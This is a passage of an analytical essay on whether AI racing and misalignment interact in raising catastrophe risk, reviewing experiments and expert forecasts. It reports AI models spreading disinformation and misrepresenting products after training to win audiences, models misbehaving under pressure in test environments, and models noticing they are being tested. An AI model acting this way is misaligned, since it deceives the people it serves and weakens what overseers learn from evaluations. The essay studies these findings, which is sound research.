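The timing of GPT-4o's failures suggests that repetition was not their only cause. The first message added about 10 percentage points to the failure rate, and the second added only about 2. But the first message applied the least pressure, so GPT-4o may have been responding more to being asked again than to the pressure. A comparison group that received neutral reminders would help settle this.

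Two of the six kinds of pressure resemble racing: time pressure and financial pressure, which includes losing market share to competitors. The average final score was 46.4% under time pressure and 49.0% under financial pressure, compared with 42.8% to 48.2% under the other four kinds. Competition therefore doesn't stand out from other reasons to finish the task, such as a shortage of computing resources.

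### Training models to win an audience

Competition plays a more direct part in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), where two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another language model played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each small model on the winning messages. In one version, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

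The training worked, and misconduct usually increased with it. Rates rose in nine of the ten combinations of a model with a type of misconduct. The paper's abstract gives five of the increases in relative terms, the largest being 188.6% more disinformation on social media. The absolute rates behind them, along with the one case that went the other way, are:

| Type of misconduct | Before training | After training | Change in points | Relative change |
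|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media disinformation (Qwen) | 1.66% | 4.79% | +3.13 | +188.6% |
| Campaign disinformation (Qwen) | 5.70% | 6.97% | +1.27 | +22.3% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour (Qwen) | 1.60% | 1.86% | +0.26 | +16.3% |
| Misrepresentation in sales (Llama) | 2.28% | 2.60% | +0.32 | +14.0% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric (Qwen) | 26.69% | 30.01% | +3.32 | +12.5% |
| Social media disinformation (Llama) | 7.78% | 5.53% | -2.25 | -28.9% |

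The largest and smallest relative increases are almost the same size in percentage points. Per 1,000 messages of each kind, training added about 31 posts with disinformation and 33 campaign statements with populist rhetoric. The relative increase in disinformation is 15 times as large almost entirely because the baselines differ. The two increases aren't necessarily equally important, since a false report of a death toll may do more harm than a populist slogan.

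The abstract also combines results from different models. It reports Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share alongside Qwen's increases in campaign disinformation and populism. The training that produced those increases raised Qwen's vote share by only 2.4 points.

The same kind of training raised the rate of social media disinformation by 3.13 points for Qwen and lowered it by 2.25 points for Llama, which is a crossover interaction between training and the choice of model. This may be because Llama started with much more disinformation, but that is a guess based on only two models.

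These results are evidence of mediation between racing and misalignment, because they show that rewarding a model for beating rivals can make it behave worse. They are weaker evidence that competition itself is responsible, because El and Zou compare each model before and after training but don't include a group trained to please an audience without a contest. The extra misconduct could come from learning what audiences like, which a monopolist might also teach its model.

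El and Zou checked the sales results on people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. This supports the claim that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show whether the same training would increase misconduct in larger models.

### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people play competing companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which advanced them one step, and Unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 more units of experimental money per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

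Unsafe choices created a private risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings from the race, depending on their group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and losers faced none.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, participants chose it 64.0% of the time. One caption in the paper reverses this last difference.

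The positive findings come from exploratory regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest is that people followed their rivals. In the model without interactions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high when a rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against a causal reading, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. A better test of causation would pair people with a computer that chose at random.

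The evidence about race position doesn't fully support the paper's title, which says that falling behind drives unsafe development. Without interaction terms, each step of lead multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by 1.11, so leaders took slightly more risk, though the estimate isn't significant at the 5% level. With interaction terms, the multiplier is 0.79 if both players chose Safe in the previous round, but 1.23 if the participant chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe.

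Those two estimates point in opposite directions, so this would be another crossover. The difference between them is significant, but the 0.79 estimate is significant only in a version that also accounts for first-round choices. People also get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so a lead may partly reflect a willingness to take risks.

The interaction coefficients are on the log-odds scale because the researchers used logistic regression. For example, the coefficient for both players having chosen Unsafe in the previous round is 0.396, which means that the joint odds ratio is 1.49 times the product of the separate ones. This coefficient is not significant at the 5% level. Even if it were exact, it would not determine IC, which also depends on the chance of an Unsafe choice after both players chose Safe. For players at an average race position, the coefficient and the two separate effects together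 imply an IC of 2.8 points if that chance is 5%, 9.4 points if it is 45%, and 5.0 points if it is 80%.

The experiment can't measure the effect of racing because every pair raced for the prize, and the groups differed only in private risk. People might have chosen Unsafe more than half the time even without a race, since it paid better in every round. Measuring the effect of racing would require a group with the same payments and risks but no rival, or one in which the prize didn't depend on who was ahead. Comparing that group with the racing group at two levels of private risk would fill all four cells of a two-by-two design.

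### Between an experiment and a catastrophe

Language models sometimes notice that they are in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues scanned a sample of transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4.5 had expressed a belief or suspicion that it was being tested in 30% of them, and in 69% in one of the email environments. Goal conflict increased both these remarks and misconduct, so part of its measured effect on misconduct might come from models playing along with a scenario they don't believe in. Suspicion could equally make a model behave better. The researchers considered estimating the effect of suspicion on misconduct, but the data did not provide strong evidence either way.

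The test environments were also unusual by design. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misconduct in the first versions, so they changed the environments until some appeared. This can create false effects. If researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves and then remove the threat, misconduct will probably fall, because they chose details that happened to produce misconduct with the threat in place. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each change on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors.

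That precaution protects the comparison of factors, but it can't make the rates realistic, and additive interaction depends on them. Suppose that tuning an environment raises the baseline from 1% to 50% and leaves two odds ratios of 2 unchanged. IC then falls from 0.9 to -3.3 percentage points. The experiment would suggest that two safeguards are complements when, at the realistic baseline of 1%, they are partial substitutes.

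Even after the tuning, many models never misbehaved in some environments. GPT-5 did not misbehave in ten of the 11, including one with 793 samples. Zero cases in 793 samples is still compatible with a true rate of almost 0.4%, which would mean nearly 4,000 cases if the same situation arose a million times. A rate too low to study in an experiment may therefore still matter for widely used systems.

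Most of the misconduct in these studies is also far from catastrophic. One of El and Zou's examples is a sales pitch that says a watch case is made of silicone, though the product description doesn't mention silicone, and another is a post that reports 80 deaths instead of 78. In one environment that Järviniemi and colleagues used, many models approved a flawed system because they had not read all the files, which looks more like carelessness than misalignment.

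Suppose that one in 1,000 failures of the kind in *PropensityBench* led to a disaster, regardless of what caused the failure. All four average probabilities would then shrink by a factor of 1,000, and IC would fall from 3.4 points to 0.0034. The multiplicative interaction would stay at 0.78, but the corresponding measure for odds ratios would fall from 0.96 to 0.78, because odds ratios approach risk ratios when risks are low. So two factors that barely interact on the odds scale in a laboratory could interact clearly on that scale when the outcome is a rare disaster.

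The assumption that the cause of a failure doesn't matter is doubtful for racing, because a developer in a hurry may also be slower to notice and contain the failure. None of the three language-model experiments put developers under pressure.

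## What conditional forecasts can and cannot supply

There are no AI catastrophes to count, and race models depend on their builders' judgements, so anyone who wants the four probabilities has to ask people for them. A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to an outcome assuming something else is true, so four of them can fill a four-cell table.

### Asking for four numbers

The safest approach is to ask forecasters for a separate probability under each combination of conditions. A forecaster might estimate the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity between 2029 and 2034 if the leading developers are racing in 2028 and their best systems are misaligned. The other three questions ask about the same outcome with racing alone, misalignment alone, and neither. Each condition needs a rule for deciding whether it holds that doesn't refer to the outcome, or forecasters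 will call a system misaligned because they imagine it causing a disaster.

Asking forecasters how much worse racing makes misalignment can produce an ambiguous answer. Suppose a forecaster gives the first three probabilities of the high-risk example (4%, 20% and 8%) and says the combination is "twice as bad as expected". The joint risk could then be 48%, twice the additive prediction, or 80%, twice the multiplicative prediction. It could also be 44%, if the forecaster meant that the two separate increases double.

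It also helps to ask how likely each combination is, because the overall risk is the average of the four cells, weighted by those likelihoods. Someone who accepts the figures in the high-risk example, gives a race a 50% chance and thinks it raises the chance of misalignment from 20% to 50% should put the overall risk at 13.6%. If the same person answers 5% when asked for the overall risk directly, at least one of their answers needs revising.

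Most surveys collect only estimates of the overall risk, which are compatible with many different tables of conditional risks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) needs the risk of catastrophe without international coordination, but the survey answers it uses allow for the possibility of coordination. The paper reasons that the risk without coordination is presumably higher and settles on 10%.

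Scenario writers have already combined some conditions. CFG, a European think tank, builds its scenarios by varying whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control it. Assigning a probability of catastrophe to each of the four combinations would produce a table of risk by speed and competition, but the table would not cover misalignment.

### Three cells for biological risk

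The closest thing to a published four-cell table concerns epidemics. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They asked respondents for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how that probability would change if AI models reached certain capabilities.

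The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. In the influenza scenario, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies both protected their models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

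The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* mentions the 0.4% soon after the 1.5%, which makes it easy to subtract one from the other. But according to the summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the 0.4% belongs with the 1.25%. If the two factors are the influenza capability and missing safeguards, the table is:

| | With safeguards | Without the added safeguards |
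|---|---|---|
| Without the capability | x | 0.3% |
| With the capability | 0.4% | 1.25% |

The summary gives no figure for x, the risk with the safeguards but without the capability. IC is 1.25 - 0.4 - 0.3 + x, or 0.55 points plus x. A probability can't be negative, and the safeguards presumably don't increase the risk, so x is between 0% and 0.3%, and IC is between 0.55 and 0.85 points. IC is positive whatever x is, so the capability and the lack of safeguards reinforce each other on the additive scale.

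The multiplicative interaction could be above or below one. It is 1.25x/(0.4 × 0.3), where x is the percentage risk with the safeguards but without the capability. This ratio ranges from 0 to 3.1 and equals one when x is 0.096. The interaction would be less than multiplicative only if the safeguards cut the risk by more than 68% even without the capability. That seems unlikely, since protection against jailbreaks achieves little if the models can give little dangerous help. But this is a guess about x, which the forecasters did not report.

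The 0.3% is also not quite right for its cell, because it is an unconditional forecast and so includes some chance that the capability arrives by 2028. If the experts put that chance at 10%, the risk without the capability would be about 0.19%, and IC would be between 0.66 and 0.85 points. The 1.25% probably also reflects any safeguards the experts already expected.

When both factors are present, adding the safeguards lowers the risk by 0.85 points and preventing the capability lowers it by 0.95. These effects overlap heavily, so once the safeguards are in place, preventing the capability lowers the risk by only another 0.1 to 0.4 points.

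A second estimate covers only the cells where both factors are absent or both are present, so it cannot show how the factors interact. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* concludes that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI increased by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also enabled them to plan an attack. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the estimate and arrived at similar medians, with high uncertainty.

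The forecasts put the risk at 0.15% with neither capability and 1.0% with both, but don't cover either capability alone. If each capability alone leaves the risk at 0.15%, the interaction contrast (IC) is 0.85 percentage points. If each alone raises it to 1.0%, IC is -0.85 points. An estimate for either capability by itself would have narrowed this range considerably.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

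Forecasts of AI catastrophe usually vary one condition at a time. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts gave forecasts in May and June 2026 of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave forecasts for a slow world, where AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

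| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for the two later dates. Rapid progress isn't the same as racing, but one reason forecasters gave, that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, also applies to racing. Each figure covers futures with and without a race, and with and without misalignment, so none of them belongs in a single cell of a table that crosses those two factors.

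In an August 2025 pilot with the same institute, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about extreme events such as disasters on the scale of Covid-19. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. When asked to suppose that AI progress had accelerated threefold, both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, although the superforecasters' change was minimal in percentage points. People who disagree about the level of risk may still agree on the ratio by which a factor raises it, but 18 people are too few to rely on.

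Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics (racing) within five years at 16.6%, or about 7% if governments and organisations made pragmatic efforts to reduce AI risks. For misalignment, the figures were about 17% and 9%. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

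The cells for racing only and misalignment only require the probability of a catastrophe given that one factor is present and the other absent. The 16.6% and 17% are probabilities of a catastrophe from racing and from misalignment, so they cannot fill those cells. A disaster in which a hurried company released a misaligned system could count towards both figures. Different people also supplied them, because experts rated only the risks in their own area. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability of several catastrophes, and they warn that such catastrophes are probably correlated.

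Gan starts from the most direct forecast conditional on racing, the AI Futures Project's 75% for development at full speed, and adds that Greenblatt (2025) gives the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The 75% figure is an average of p01 and p11, weighted by how likely misalignment is in a race.

Gan's corresponding figure of 5.8% under a common speed limit comes from the model, not from forecasters, and it depends on the 75% starting risk. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the risk under the common rule is 3.8%, and the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 points to 21. Removing the contest for the prize, on its own, also no longer reduces risk more than making each laboratory count all the danger it causes.

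None of these forecasts fills all four cells for racing and misalignment. Estimates for the separate steps towards catastrophe have also been scarce. In March 2025, *The Economics of p(doom)* reported no known expert estimates for the four components into which it divides the risk.

### Averaging experts who disagree

Suppose two experts did supply complete tables, one the low-risk example and the other the high-risk example, and a government considers the two tables equally likely to be right.

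| | p00 | p10 | p01 | p11 | IC | Multiplicative interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.8 points | 2 |
| Second expert | 4% | 20% | 8% | 32% | 8 points | 0.8 |
| Average of the two measures | | | | | 4.4 points | 1.4 |
| Table of averaged probabilities | 2.05% | 10.15% | 4.1% | 16.6% | 4.4 points | 0.82 |

The government gets the same IC whether it averages the experts' ICs or calculates IC from their averaged probabilities. This holds for any weights, because IC only adds and subtracts the cells. The multiplicative interaction multiplies and divides them, so the two methods can give different results. The experts' multiplicative interactions average 1.4, which suggests that the ratios more than multiply, but the averaged table has an interaction below 1, meaning that they less than multiply. Even if the government were 90% confident in the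 first expert, the averaged table would have a multiplicative interaction of 0.94, because the second expert's probabilities are so much larger.

The benefits of policies are risk differences, so they average in the same way. Ending racing where systems are misaligned therefore lowers the expected risk by 16.6 - 10.15 = 6.45 percentage points. A government that instead applied the average multiplicative interaction of 1.4 to the averaged single-factor risks would estimate the joint risk at 28.4%, when it should expect 16.6%. For someone who has to act before finding out which expert is right, this is a strong argument for the additive measure.

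If the government instead pooled the two experts' tables by geometric mean, multiplying their probabilities for each cell and taking the square root, the multiplicative interaction would be 1.26, the geometric mean of the experts' 2 and 0.8. The IC would be 3.1 points instead of 4.4. Geometric means have some appeal when the experts are making noisy guesses at the same small number, since an ordinary average mostly reflects the highest guess. But if the tables are two rival accounts of the world, each with a 50% chance of being right, the rules of probability require the ordinary average.

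Medians preserve neither measure. For example, three experts might all start from a baseline risk of 1%. One thinks only racing matters and that it raises the risk to 5%. Another thinks the same of misalignment, and the third thinks neither makes any difference. None of them believes in an interaction on any scale, and the average IC is zero. But the median risk is 1% at baseline, with racing alone and with misalignment alone, and 5% with both, which looks like a pure interaction of 4 points.

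This is a problem for the biological-risk table, because its entries are medians. The range of 0.55 to 0.85 points describes those medians, and individual experts' ICs could be quite different. Researchers have good reason to use medians, because one extreme answer can distort an average. If one of 46 experts answered 50%, that answer alone would add about 1.1 points to the average, nearly as much as the whole median risk of 1.25%. A better defence would be to calculate IC separately for each expert, publish the spread, and exclude any outlying expert from all four cells, not just the one with the extreme answer.

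### When a condition carries news

A conditional forecast also reflects what the condition would reveal about the world. In *Conditional on the following events*, a market on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, traders put the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100 at 45% if an AI system is shut down for power-seeking before 2050, and at 13% if none is. Few people traded in this market. A shutdown would be a sign that AI systems had started to seek power, which is presumably why the traders gave the higher figure, rather than because they thought shutting down a dangerous system would more than triple the risk.

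Racing can likewise be evidence of a higher risk without causing it. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out very powerful, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, or weak, with a 1% risk. Racing has no effect on either risk, but companies race in 90% of the powerful cases and only 10% of the weak ones. An accurate forecaster would then put the risk at 9.1% if there is a race and 1.9% if there isn't, even though a treaty that stopped the race would not reduce the risk.

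Conditional forecasts can also err in the other direction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a serious effort to coordinate is unlikely if the risk appears to be very low. Coordination would therefore be a sign of danger, and a forecast conditional on it could make coordination seem less useful than it is. This is again confounding, but it occurs in the forecaster's reasoning, so no data set can correct for it.

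METR's pilot shows that forecasters can interpret the same condition differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. The two groups were therefore partly answering different questions.

Sometimes a researcher only wants to know how much a result would change a forecast. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about a trial that tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The median forecaster put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The trial itself can't cause an outbreak, so the whole increase reflects what forecasters would learn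 from the result. The size of the increase is useful for deciding which evidence to collect, but it doesn't measure the effect of any policy.

The question must specify why the condition holds if the forecasts are to get closer to the effect of an intervention. Forecasters could suppose that a treaty ends the race in January 2027 for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI looks, and that everything else up to that date is as they expect. They could also answer separately for more and less capable systems, though this would double the number of questions. Misalignment is harder to handle, because nobody can end it by treaty, and learning that systems are misaligned would also be evidence that alignment is difficult.

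### Small and inconsistent probabilities

Even questions free of this problem require people to judge very small numbers. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave answers for the outbreak between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. They were not especially accurate about larger numbers either. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with access to AI to complete the three main laboratory tasks, but 5.2% did. The virologists, who knew the work best, had a median forecast of 40%.

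The additive measure is less sensitive to errors in a small baseline. If the first expert had given a baseline of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, IC would rise only from 0.8 to 0.9 points, but the multiplicative interaction would double from 2 to 4. Rounding can be an even bigger problem. In whole percentages, the low-risk example becomes 0%, 0%, 0% and 1%, so IC is 1 point and the multiplicative interaction is undefined. Forecasters would do better to answer in cases per 10,000.

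Answers can also contradict one another. Another pair of prices from the same Manifold market puts the risk at 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years between 2023 and 2030, and 5% if it doesn't. The overall risk must lie between the two figures in each pair, so the revenue prices imply that it is at most 13%, and the shutdown prices imply that it is at least 13%. Apart from rounding, both pairs can be right only if the revenue growth is certain and a shutdown for power-seeking is impossible. IC combines four such numbers, and an inconsistency of a few points could easily reverse its sign.

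Forecasters improve when they can compare their answers with what happened, but only one of the four combinations will occur, and no one could score the forecasts after human extinction. A less severe outcome would provide feedback sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Researchers could ask for the probability of such an event under each of the four combinations, over a shorter period. The resulting IC would not carry over to a catastrophe, because when an outcome is this likely, even two independent causes would overlap enough to make the IC clearly negative.
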